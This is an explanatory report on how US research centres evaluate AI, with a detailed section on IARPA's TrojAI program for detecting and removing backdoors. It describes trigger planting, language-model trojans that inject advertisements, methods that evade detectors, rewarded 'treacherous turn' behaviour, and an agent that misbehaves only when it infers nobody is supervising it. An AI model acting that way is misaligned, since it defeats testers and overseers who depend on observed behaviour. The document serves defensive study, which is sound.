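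Other developers have adopted MAITE to some extent. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the company Kitware, imitates the image faults that real sensors produce, and NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* explains how to use those faults as MAITE augmentations. XAITK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes similar wrappers for Kitware's tool for showing which parts of an image influenced a model. These documents don't show how many defense programs use the tools in real purchases.

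### One detector, two sets of images

To test a company's vehicle detector for the Army, testers might start in an ordinary office with public aerial photographs. They would write one wrapper for the detector and another for the photographs, then choose a metric. A common one divides the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. If each box covers 800 pixels and they share 600, the total is 1,000 and the score is 0.6. The testers might count any score above 0.5 as a correct detection.

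They run the test, fix their mistakes, add haze and run it again. They can do all of this openly, with help from the company and from people without clearance.

Then a cleared team copies the software to a classified network and writes one new wrapper for the restricted images. The detector, the haze and the metric stay the same. If the detector found 90 percent of the vehicles in the public photographs but finds only 60 percent in the restricted ones, the team knows the drop comes from the images or their labels and not from a change in the scoring. Both the restricted images and the test results stay on the classified network.

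The shared definitions can't catch every mistake. Software can automatically check that a dataset returns the right types of data, but not that its labels mean the same thing as the detector's. If label 3 is "truck" for the detector and "tank" in the restricted images, the test will run without errors but the score will be meaningless. Someone with access to both label lists has to compare them.

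Sealed products are harder to test. The toolbox's search for worst-case changes requires data on how the loss responds to each pixel, but a MAITE model only has to take in images and return answers. A company can therefore withhold that data and still meet MAITE's definition of a model. Lincoln's staff had asked NIST for an interface that would expose more of a system's inner state than MAITE requires.

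### What stays closed

Access to some of Lincoln's test tools is restricted. Anyone can install MAITE, but in 2024 CDAO limited its shared collection of JATIC tools to people with a military, government, FFRDC or UARC email address. Lincoln says it also wrote software that generates realistic missile radar signals for training and testing AI, and gave it to the Missile Defense Agency and industry partners. Lincoln does not appear to have published a set of scores for named defense systems.

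Withholding the scores makes sense because an enemy could use a fielded detector's robustness curve to estimate how much disguise would fool it. If the test images are also secret, suppliers can practice with the open software but can't tune their products to the test.

Outsiders can check the tool but not how anyone used it. A tester who sets ε too low will get a reassuring curve even if the software works correctly. The choice of images and the pass mark matter just as much, and these are usually restricted along with the results. The open code is therefore good evidence that Lincoln knows how to test vision models, but much weaker evidence that any particular defense system has been tested well.

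### Language models and agents

The public record is thinnest on language models and agents, the systems that agencies now most want to use. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 2025 guide to MAITE covers image classification and object detection. The same design could handle a multiple-choice test for a language model, where each question has one right answer. It is less suited to testing an agent, because each action the agent takes changes its next input. Testing an agent requires a simulated environment and a record of every step, as in MITRE's OCCULT.

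Hou and Lax (2026), from Lincoln, reviewed other researchers' work on language models in military settings. They found that in conflict simulations and coalition planning, models may fall back on aggressive or biased answers when a situation is ambiguous. Lincoln has published little, if anything, in 2025 or 2026 about its own tests of language models or agents.

Lincoln may do such tests without disclosing them, since tests of a language model on intelligence reports are the sort of work that would stay secret. It works for the intelligence agencies as well as the military, and its AI supercomputer ranked as the most powerful at any US university in 2025. But the laboratory's ability to run such tests doesn't show that it has done so. If the government wanted Lincoln to help assess frontier models, officials with clearances might know of relevant experience, but everyone else would have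 to judge the laboratory mainly on its work with images.

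## Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory: testing detectors of hidden backdoors in the TrojAI program

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) helped to run TrojAI, an intelligence research program that tested software that looks for hidden sabotage in AI models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the program in February 2019 and started it in 2020. TrojAI released its test software, thousands of the models and the scores, whereas Lincoln Laboratory publishes its test software but hardly any results. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, is much more detailed than any public account of a test at MITRE or Lincoln.

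### Backdoors, and who went looking for them

A *backdoor*, or *trojan*, is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular *trigger*, and then it does what the attacker wants. IARPA's web page *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, a researcher there needed only hours to put a backdoor into a copy of a popular vision model, which then labeled people wearing the trigger as teddy bears.

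Ordinary testing misses backdoors because the test images don't contain the trigger. Attackers can plant backdoors in many ways, such as tampering with training data (for instance, by buying expired web domains that still host pieces of a public dataset) or altering a finished model and posting it online under a similar name. TrojAI therefore assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and can't see how the supplier trained it.

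So far, hidden backdoors have been seen mostly in laboratories. Reese and colleagues report that testing models from public repositories with the program's detectors revealed no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the detectors may have missed some attacks.

Four teams, led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International, built the detectors. Much of the work came from their university partners, such as Purdue and Indiana. APL, NIST, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department FFRDC, did the testing. NIST ran the test server. APL led an effort to find out why detectors caught some trojans and missed others, and the Software Engineering Institute studied subtler ways to plant trojans.

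Nobody in this arrangement evaluated their own product, unlike in MITRE's hospital robot pilot. However, the teams wrote the final report's chapters on their own methods, so the scores from NIST's server deserve more trust than the teams' descriptions.

### How the sealed test worked

The testers first made the models. For the early image rounds, they placed traffic signs on street photographs and put a colored polygon on some of the signs. They changed the labels of those pictures and trained a model on the mixture, so that it learned to misread a sign with the polygon. A model might learn only that the polygon means "speed limit", so the testers also put polygons on other kinds of sign and left those labels correct. They trained clean models for comparison. Over the whole program they made 19,264 models, about half with trojans.

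Each round had three sets of models. In the June 2020 round, the teams got 1,000 models to practice on. NIST kept 100 as a hidden test set and another 100 as a *holdout* set, which it used more sparingly.

Each team packed its detector into a *container*, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded the file to Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each one to a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no connection to the internet or to NIST's own network, and ran the detector there on the hidden models, which the team never saw. For each model, the detector had to return a probability that the model contained a trojan.

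IARPA wanted a tool that works automatically. If the teams had received the hidden models, a person could have examined each one by hand. The sealed machine prevented this, and it also protected NIST, which was running outsiders' code on government computers. Sending the models to the teams would have been simpler, because research code often breaks when its developers aren't there to fix it.

NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard. According to NIST's *Results*, the tables show each submission's score with its margin of error, the running time and any software errors. Only the team that submitted a detector received its detailed logs.

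Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so a team could gradually fit its detector to the test set without seeing the hidden models, for example by trying fifty versions and keeping the best one. The holdout set was meant to detect this overfitting.

### Scoring a probability

The main score at first was *cross-entropy*, which measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the truth. Let y be 1 if a model has a trojan and 0 if it is clean, and let p be the detector's answer. The score for that model is

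−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The detector's overall score is the average across all the models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets −ln 0.5, or 0.693, on every model. One that answers 0.9 for a trojaned model gets −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If it answers 0.9 for a clean model, it gets −ln 0.1, or 2.303.

The pass mark in the first round was 0.3465, half the score a detector would get by always answering 0.5. Four teams passed on the test set by scoring below it. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) gives the results from when NIST ran these teams' detectors on the holdout models. The best entries from two teams, IceTorch and Perspecta, passed again with scores of 0.225 and 0.281. The other two teams failed, with 0.399 and 0.414. NIST concluded that the teams collectively had not overfitted the test set. The evidence is thin either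 way, because with only 100 models the margins of error were around 0.1, and only IceTorch's score was clearly below the pass mark.

Cross-entropy also rewarded caution, which had little to do with finding trojans. Suppose a detector judges ten models and gets nine right. If it gives each verdict a probability of 0.99, the single mistake adds 4.605 to the total loss and the average is 0.47, which fails. If it makes the same verdicts but gives each one 0.9, the average is 0.325, which passes. Teams soon learned to make their probabilities less extreme and spent a lot of time adjusting them.

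The program eventually changed its main measure to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A detector can do better than guessing on AUC and far worse than guessing on cross-entropy. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times worse than answering 0.5 every time.

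AUC is fairer to the people who build detectors, but it doesn't give buyers a cutoff score for rejecting a model. A procurement office needs one because it usually has to accept or reject a single model rather than rank many.

### Inspecting weights or reconstructing triggers

The teams developed two main ways to find a trojan. *Weight analysis* uses only the numbers inside the model. The software calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weights, along with some measures from linear algebra. A second program, trained on models known to be clean or trojaned, then checks for the patterns that trojans leave. This method is fast, and ICSI's software analyzed every model in one malware round in about nine minutes.

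*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change to the input that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different examples. The search resembles the one in Lincoln's toolbox. If a tiny patch makes the model label nearly every stop sign as a speed limit sign, the model is suspect. The buyer also gets a picture of the probable trigger, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor.

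Scanning takes a lot of computing time because the attacker's chosen wrong answer is unknown, and the software may have to try every possible one. Models that find several objects in one picture take even longer to scan. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while the program allowed ten minutes. Purdue's team cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

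The table compares the highest AUC that the teams reported for each approach in five rounds.

| Round | What the models did | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Found objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Found objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Spotted malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
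| February 2024 | Spotted malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew. The table only partly supports this, since weight analysis did clearly better in September 2022. The two object-detection rounds probably explain more. In August 2022 the models came from two designs and a single dataset, so a detector could learn what a clean model normally looks like. The February 2023 models were more varied, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75 while the score for trigger inversion hardly changed.

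Weight analysis needs a collection of similar models whose history is known, which a buyer with one unusual model from one supplier won't have. ICSI found that the method also became less accurate as model size increased on a fixed dataset, probably because a large model can spread the trojan over many small changes.

Indiana's researchers developed GRASP, a way of planting trojans that makes the trigger much harder for trigger inversion to find. The TrojAI testers made their rounds harder over time, but they didn't try to beat a particular detector, as an attacker who had read the published code could. The scores therefore probably overstate somewhat how well the detectors work.

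### Scores that did not carry over

NIST warns on its results page that a score applies only to the dataset used in the test. To see how much this mattered, the testers took detectors from three image rounds in 2020 and 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. SRI's February 2021 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on the two earlier sets. The February detectors from one of the Peraton-led group's teams, which included Purdue, also worked well on the August 2020 models and tolerably on those from December.

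All three rounds used traffic-sign classifiers, so the changes between them were small. Adapting a method from images to text took the teams significant extra work.

The check for overfitting within a round was more encouraging. Detectors often did better on the practice models than on the hidden ones, so they had partly memorized the practice set, but they did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set. Repeated submissions had therefore revealed little about the hidden models, which is good evidence that the sealed design worked.

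Even a test that is kept secret covers very few of the possible cases. The testers estimated that their choices for the February 2021 round, such as the type of model and the size of the trigger, allowed about 900 million combinations, but they had only around 300 models to analyze.

Detectors also flagged some models that no attacker had altered. A model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass, and a patch of grass then works much like a planted trigger. These flaws, called "natural" trojans in the final report, caused many false alarms, particularly in the August 2020 round, when the testers had not yet trained the models to resist small changes to their inputs.

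Purdue addressed this problem with Ex-Ray, a tool that checks whether a suspected trigger merely imitates the normal differences between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that looks like the second person's nose will make the model confuse them. Ex-Ray treats such a trigger as natural. It raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

Whether a natural trojan should count as a false alarm depends on what the buyer wants to know. An investigator who suspects the supplier of sabotage would count it as one. A commander who has to rely on the model may not care whether the trojan was planted, because an enemy who discovers a natural trigger such as grass can use it just as well as a planted patch.

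### Removing a trojan

A large model is expensive to throw away, so in 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover repair. A repair has to stop the trigger from working without spoiling the model. The leaderboard combined the two in a score called *fidelity*:

(A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A is the share of attempts in which the trigger works, C is the model's accuracy on normal inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 95 percent to 19 percent, the first factor is 0.8. If accuracy falls from 90 percent to 81 percent at the same time, the second factor is 0.9, and the fidelity is their product, 0.72.

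On images, SRI reached at least 0.94 with a method that corrects a model's internal activity while the model runs. SRI trained the correction on 288 similar models, half of them trojaned. A buyer would rarely have such a collection.

Results were much worse for language models, whose accuracy the leaderboard measured with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The best entry by late December 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, and after its repairs the triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40 percent, but its models then scored 25 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing on an exam with four choices per question.

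Even the score of 0.52 is less impressive than it appears, because the average includes clean models, for which the first factor is set at 1. Judging from the leaderboard averages, about 9 of the 21 hidden models were clean, so a method that left every model untouched would have scored about 0.43.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan is still an unsolved problem. An agency that repairs a trojaned model can reduce the danger but can't be sure the model is clean.

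### Why language models defeated the older methods

In the first round on large language models, in April 2024, Purdue and SRI both got a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the 12 hidden models. But these trojans were simple. A fixed trigger phrase produced a fixed response, and the testers had trained the models so heavily on both that the models would reveal them. For example, a model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" by itself.

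Purdue's detector, BAIT, uses a similar weakness in the responses, so it can detect a backdoor without finding the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of a planted response and lets the model continue. If the model produces the same sentence with near certainty, whatever the prompt, it has probably memorized that sentence as the response to a trigger.

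For the October 2024 round, the testers removed this clue by using trojans with no fixed response. In one example, the model answers the user's question correctly and then moves into an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. It writes a new advertisement each time, so there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to recover. All detectors in this round had an AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than always answering with a probability of 0.5.

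Trigger inversion was difficult with text. Software can change a pixel slightly and check whether the model's output moves toward the wrong answer, but words have no intermediate values to test. The number of possible phrases is also enormous, and a trigger can be a topic, such as computer science, with no fixed wording. Weight analysis is harder on large models, and the teams had only 11 models to practice on.

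The final report describes large language models as a security crisis and traditional detection methods as obsolete. The program's own tests provide fairly little evidence for this, since only 194 of its 19,264 models were language models and the largest had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Still, the gap between the two rounds is hard to dismiss, because a modest change in the trojan's design took the detectors from perfect to nearly useless in six months.

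One method did better on an easier problem. The testers trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity when a trojan was active. The average AUC was 0.935 across trojans in 40 models from the simpler round. But the testers needed examples containing the trigger to train these classifiers, and a buyer doesn't know the trigger.

### Why the program was open, and what its authors would change

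According to the final report, IARPA published so much because it wanted help from researchers around the world and had planned for public data and a public leaderboard from the start. The program's design also made publishing easier. The testers built their own models from street scenes, public malware collections and other open material, so they had no agency's system to protect. They had to hide the test models only for as long as the contest required, and after the first round NIST arranged to publish those too.

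Openness brought some of the benefits that IARPA hoped for. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, program manager Kristopher Reese counted more than 150 publications and said that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which was not part of TrojAI, had built on the program's data. However, fewer outsiders took part than IARPA had wanted, and at the time of the interview it was still undecided whether the final report would be published.

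During the program, the testers replaced the main score, gave the teams fewer practice models so that detectors would have to generalize, and dropped the fixed trigger responses that had made the language-model tests too easy. The NIST researchers who studied the detectors' blind spots want better control over the conditions in future rounds. In the February 2021 round, so few models had been trained with much simulated rain or fog that the researchers couldn't tell whether bad weather hid trojans. Researchers at Peraton and Indiana suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to confirm what it finds.

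Reese and colleagues recommend that agencies and companies check where their data and models come from and have a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before critical use, because no single safeguard is enough. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the certification body could be something like an "Underwriters Lab" for AI, after the organization that certifies electrical products, and that it could help the government judge models that companies offer for sale. MITRE's proposed network of assurance labs would do a similar job. TrojAI's results suggest that such a body would not yet have a reliable test for trojans in language models.

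### The laboratory's own experiments

In its main analysis, APL examined which features of a model or trojan made detection easier. It also took the best detector from each team and trained a program to combine their outputs. In ten of the first eleven rounds, the combination beat the best single detector. In the February 2021 image round, for example, cross-entropy fell from 0.322 to 0.228. The combining program was trained on other models from the same hidden set, so a buyer should expect a smaller gain. Still, the result suggests that the teams' detectors made different mistakes and that an agency would benefit from running several.

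The researchers then used software that looks for cause and effect in data. They found that training models to resist small changes to their inputs might affect backdoor detection. They hadn't expected this, but other analyses in the program found the same link. Backdoors also seemed easier to detect in image models with two triggers than in those with one.

APL and the university's engineering school set up the Institute for Assured Autonomy to study how people can come to rely on machines that act by themselves. The same problem arose on a small scale in TrojAI, with simulated agents that learn by trial and error. In the first round with such agents, an agent crossed a grid to reach a green square while avoiding lava, unless a trigger made it walk into the lava.

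That first trigger altered the signal between the agent's sensor and its model, which a real attacker could rarely do. Chace Ashcraft and Kiran Karra of APL had described triggers that can occur in the agent's surroundings, and in the next round the testers used one such trigger, a cross made of five lava squares. The testers later trained a simulated vehicle to drive at an obstacle when other objects flanked or followed it. Detectors worked well on these small agents. SRI's detector reached an AUC of 1.00 in both lava rounds by measuring how each part of the scene affected the agent's choices.

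The testers also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well only until its overseers can no longer stop it. They rewarded agents for this behavior in simple simulations, but no agent learned it without further help. Agents learned it easily when the testers planted it as a trojan.

TrojAI offers less evidence of how well APL could test the language models and agents that agencies are considering now, because the program's last language model rounds were in October 2024. According to the final report, the next backdoors will probably be in agents that use tools and keep memories. Outside researchers have already built a backdoored agent that uses cues, such as a setting that lets it act without confirmation, to infer whether a person is supervising it. It misbehaves only if it infers that nobody is, so a tester who watches it closely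 may never trigger the backdoor.

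## Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute: measuring operators' trust and handling AI security flaws

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department FFRDC, helped TrojAI study ways of planting trojans in a model before anyone uses it. It has also worked on how far operators should rely on an AI system once it is in use, and on what to do when someone finds a security flaw in it.

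In 2023 the institute and the Defense Department's research and engineering office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to work on operators' trust. Although it is called a center, CaTE is not itself an FFRDC. No established standards existed for testing or measuring that trust, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. Kim Sablon, the defense official in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, spoke of "a balance of roles and responsibilities between humans and machines" in GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*.

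### What calibrated trust means

Operators have *calibrated trust* when they rely on a system as much as its measured reliability warrants. In an invented example, an AI aid labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. The aid is right 90 percent of the time in clear weather but only 60 percent in fog. Operators who judge for themselves are right 75 percent of the time in both conditions. Three operators each see 100 vehicles in clear weather and 100 in fog.

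| Operator | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Total right, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts too much: always accepts the aid's label | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Trusts too little: always ignores the aid | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Has calibrated trust: accepts the label in clear weather and ignores it in fog | 90 | 75 | 165 |

The operator who trusts the aid too much loses 15 vehicles in fog, and the one who trusts it too little loses 15 in clear weather. On average, the aid is right 75 percent of the time, as often as the operators are, so a test report that gave only this average would not help them decide when to use it. Testers have to measure reliability separately for conditions that an operator can recognize, such as fog.

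Trust can be well calibrated even when the system is bad, as when an operator ignores a useless aid. Counting correct labels also treats all mistakes alike. If the label decides whether a weapon fires, mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one is usually much worse than the reverse, so a sensible operator would want more evidence before accepting "military" than before accepting "civilian".

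### The Army's attempt to measure trust in armed robots

As part of CaTE, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey set out to measure soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons. Questionnaires about trust in automation already existed, but their data came mostly from civilians and young service members with little field experience. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory collected new data from 114 soldiers at six events. Most of the events involved armed drones, four-legged robots carrying weapons, or both.

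| Event | Soldiers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Soldiers planned two attacks, first without robots and then with the robots the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Experienced soldiers watched four drone systems, handled them and heard explanations of their failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Soldiers fought with a simulated drone and four-legged robot while researchers measured how much they relied on them |
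| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Soldiers used systems from several suppliers against a live opponent for three weeks, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Soldiers used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Eighteen soldiers dropped training rounds from a drone, and six others trained with an armed four-legged robot |

The researchers wrote their own questionnaire with advice from soldiers at West Point. It asks soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying hidden, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. At several events, soldiers answered it before training, after training and after using the system, so the researchers could see whether trust changed with experience. The researchers also spent a month with soldiers who were learning and using new equipment, with recorders on the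 soldiers' uniforms and cameras around the exercise.

To check the questionnaire, Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. If the questions all measure trust, each group should make sense as a part of it. Three groups did, covering whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth was odd because its questions were worded in favor of trust but ran in the opposite direction from the others. The researchers concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust" and partly blamed confusing questions that asked two things at once. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, a small number for this method.

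The live-fire event came closest to testing whether soldiers' trust was calibrated. The researchers split the 18 drone users into three groups and gave each a system with a different level of success. With calibrated trust, the soldiers with the worst drone should have trusted it least. But the exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six users could adjust the sights and finish a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on trust, but they don't report how the three groups' answers differed.

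The study doesn't yet show whether soldiers trust these weapons too much or too little. The researchers were still analyzing their data in 2025 and said future funding would support the rest of the work. The tabletop discussions took place in a classified space, and the laboratory had to screen the transcripts before using them.

### CaTE's guidebook and the department's own

On April 11, 2025, CaTE published its guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Once someone activates them, these weapons can pick and attack targets by themselves. The guidebook, by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, gives recommendations for developing, testing, evaluating, verifying and validating such weapons (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). It covers both how trustworthy the system is and how much its operator trusts it.

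The invented drone aid shows why both matter at each stage.

- *Development.* The developers could make the aid display its confidence in each label, so that operators have some warning in fog.
- *Testing and evaluation.* Testing would produce the figures of 90 and 60 percent. In evaluation, officials would judge whether 60 percent in fog is good enough for the mission.
- *Verification.* Engineers would check the aid against its written specification, which might require a label within one second.
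- *Validation.* Real operators would try to do their job with it. An aid that meets its whole specification could still fail here if operators accept its labels in fog.

CaTE also addresses ethics and has written companion guides, including one on designing teams of people and machines (*CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust*, 2026).

Two months before CaTE published its guidebook, another office under the same under secretary of defense issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It is broader than CaTE's because it covers AI-enabled systems in general. It is mainly for government test teams, though, while CaTE also advises on development. The department starts from the premise that testers can no longer try everything. A tiny change in input can change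 a model's output, and developers may alter the system before the testers have finished, so a good result in one test is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the next situation.

The department's main answer is to bring testers in while developers are still building the model. Testers should also help write testable requirements and use mathematical proof to supplement physical trials where possible. The fourth recommendation, which is closest to CaTE's work, is that testers share their results with the system's designers and with those planning how troops will use it, and that they test calibrated trust and human-machine teaming early enough to avoid expensive redesign. For the drone aid, this might mean finding the problem with fog before the Army has written its training course.

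It is hard to credit CaTE's guidebook with any of this, because the department's guidebook came first. CaTE, at work since 2023, may have influenced the department's guidebook in other ways, but the idea is older than CaTE. Mezzacappa and colleagues note that in 2022 the department made "warfighter trust" a tenet of its responsible AI strategy and called for training, monitoring and user feedback to support it.

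CaTE's influence would most likely appear in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which came out in September 2025, five months after CaTE's. It has sections on trust and on measuring how well people and autonomous systems work together. The department's official guidance now includes trust as something to test, but that doesn't show that the department took any particular method from CaTE. The department wrote that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems were "not yet comprehensive or mature", which fits the Army's trouble with its questionnaire. The guidebook is "not a directive", so it doesn't require test teams to measure trust.

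### From a reported flaw to a public warning

The institute's work on security flaws is much older. The institute created the first computer emergency response team, and its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) still handles reports of software flaws. In August 2023 it added an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which was fully operational by October. The team concentrates on AI systems used by defense and national security organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It handles ordinary software flaws in AI products, attacks that exploit the way a model learns, and attacks that combine the two.

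Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product often tells only the company that made it, although dozens of other products may contain the same code or model. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team's work, as saying that the finder usually isn't "looking across all the vendors." CERT/CC therefore acts as a go-between, in roughly these steps.

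1. *Report.* The finder fills in CERT/CC's own form or one on FLARE-AI, an open-source site, new in 2026, that the institute helped to build. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard report and sends it to whichever recipients the finder chooses, including CERT/CC.
2. *Review.* CERT/CC and AISIRT staff check an AI report and decide whether to take the case. CERT/CC can turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because it lacks the time.
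3. *Contact.* CERT/CC tells the vendor and plans to publish, normally 45 days after it first tried to make contact.
4. *Repair.* If the vendor replies, the two work on a fix and warn other companies whose products include the faulty code. If it doesn't, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself.
5. *Publication.* The vendor and the finder usually see a draft a week or two ahead. CERT/CC then publishes a *vulnerability note*, and the flaw gets a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem.

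A vendor can ask for more time but can't block the note. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the 45-day rule applies whether or not a fix exists, and CERT/CC posts a vendor's objections alongside its own account. This is unusually good public evidence of its independence from developers. CERT/CC may still decide not to publish a flaw, and it may tell its government sponsors about one before it tells the public.

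### The Hugging Face case

The process worked, with some mistakes, in a 2026 case. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, maintains Transformers, a widely used software library for running them. A model's folder can include code as well as weights, and that code could be malicious, so the library is supposed to get the user's consent before downloading and running it. A researcher, Prasanna Dabi, reported that one part of the library downloaded the code before requesting consent. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on the user's computer.

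CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on August 4, 2026. It reserved a CVE number on August 25, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), and published its note on September 1. That was 28 days after the notice rather than the usual 45, and CERT/CC gave no reason for publishing early. The original version of CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) listed no fix and included no statement from the company. CERT/CC told users to avoid the affected function with models they didn't trust and to clear the folder where the files collected.

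Hugging Face released a fix on September 9. By September 24, CERT/CC had revised the note and added the company's reply, in which Hugging Face confirmed the flaw but disputed much of the rest. The original note had listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected, but the correct range was 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. Someone running version 5.16.1 could have read the first note and wrongly concluded they were safe.

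Hugging Face also disputed the flaw's severity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that sponsors CERT/CC's notes, had scored it 7.8 out of 10. Hugging Face scored it 4.3, arguing that a file that can't run without consent does limited harm. CERT/CC had warned that the library might later run a leftover file by mistake while loading a trusted model. Hugging Face replied that this couldn't happen because each file's location includes a code unique to its source, and asked for a demonstration. CERT/CC published the objection but kept its warning in the revised note.

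Hugging Face seems to have the stronger argument about severity, since CERT/CC agreed that the code couldn't run without consent. But the company published its fix only eight days after the note appeared, so the publicity may have sped up the fix. The note doesn't mention AISIRT, so the case shows how CERT/CC handles AI flaws better than it shows what the AI team adds.

Flaws in AI software now make up a good part of CERT/CC's work. Of the 15 most recently updated entries in its *Vulnerability Notes Database* on September 24, five concerned AI products. Most involved familiar mistakes, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to see something. McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill had likewise concluded from the team's first months that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities.

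That lesson probably holds better for the software around a model than for the model itself. Hugging Face could correct the order of two steps and release a new version. If a model reveals secrets in response to a cleverly phrased request, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining might only move the problem elsewhere. No public catalog lists the flaws in the classified systems that AISIRT was partly set up to protect, so outsiders can't tell whether software flaws or model flaws are more common there.

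### The 2024 paper with OpenAI

The institute has also studied how to measure models' own skill at cybersecurity. In a 2024 paper, it and OpenAI argued that exam questions are weak evidence of whether a language model can do real security work, and that testers should use realistic tasks. OpenAI had an interest in how such tests turned out, but the advice was sound, and a high quiz score would have been easier for a developer to advertise.

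MITRE took a similar approach a year later with OCCULT's simulated network. The institute's most visible step since the paper has been FLARE-AI, which passes on reports of flaws rather than scoring models. Model evaluation and flaw reporting may soon overlap, because people who can use AI to attack systems can presumably also find more flaws to report, and CERT/CC already turns away some valid reports for lack of time.

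## RAND: frontier AI risk studies paid for by government and by philanthropy

The Software Engineering Institute worked on trust and security flaws as a Defense Department center. RAND also runs centers for the government, but donors paid for its best-known studies of frontier AI, which came from a different part of the organization. Donor money lets RAND study questions that no agency has asked, but it also drew RAND into a dispute about whether a wealthy funder was gaining influence over federal AI policy.

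### The federal centers and the donor-funded side

Three of RAND's four FFRDCs each serve one part of the government: the Arroyo Center works for the Army, Project Air Force for the Air Force, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for the Department of Homeland Security. The National Defense Research Institute has the widest set of clients, including the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense intelligence agencies, according to RAND's *About NSRD*. RAND writes that all four "focus exclusively on producing studies and analysis".

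RAND's frontier AI work is now done mainly by its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which grew out of the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. None of the three is an FFRDC. RAND describes much of CAST's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors". A defense FFRDC, by contrast, needs its sponsor's approval for each piece of work.

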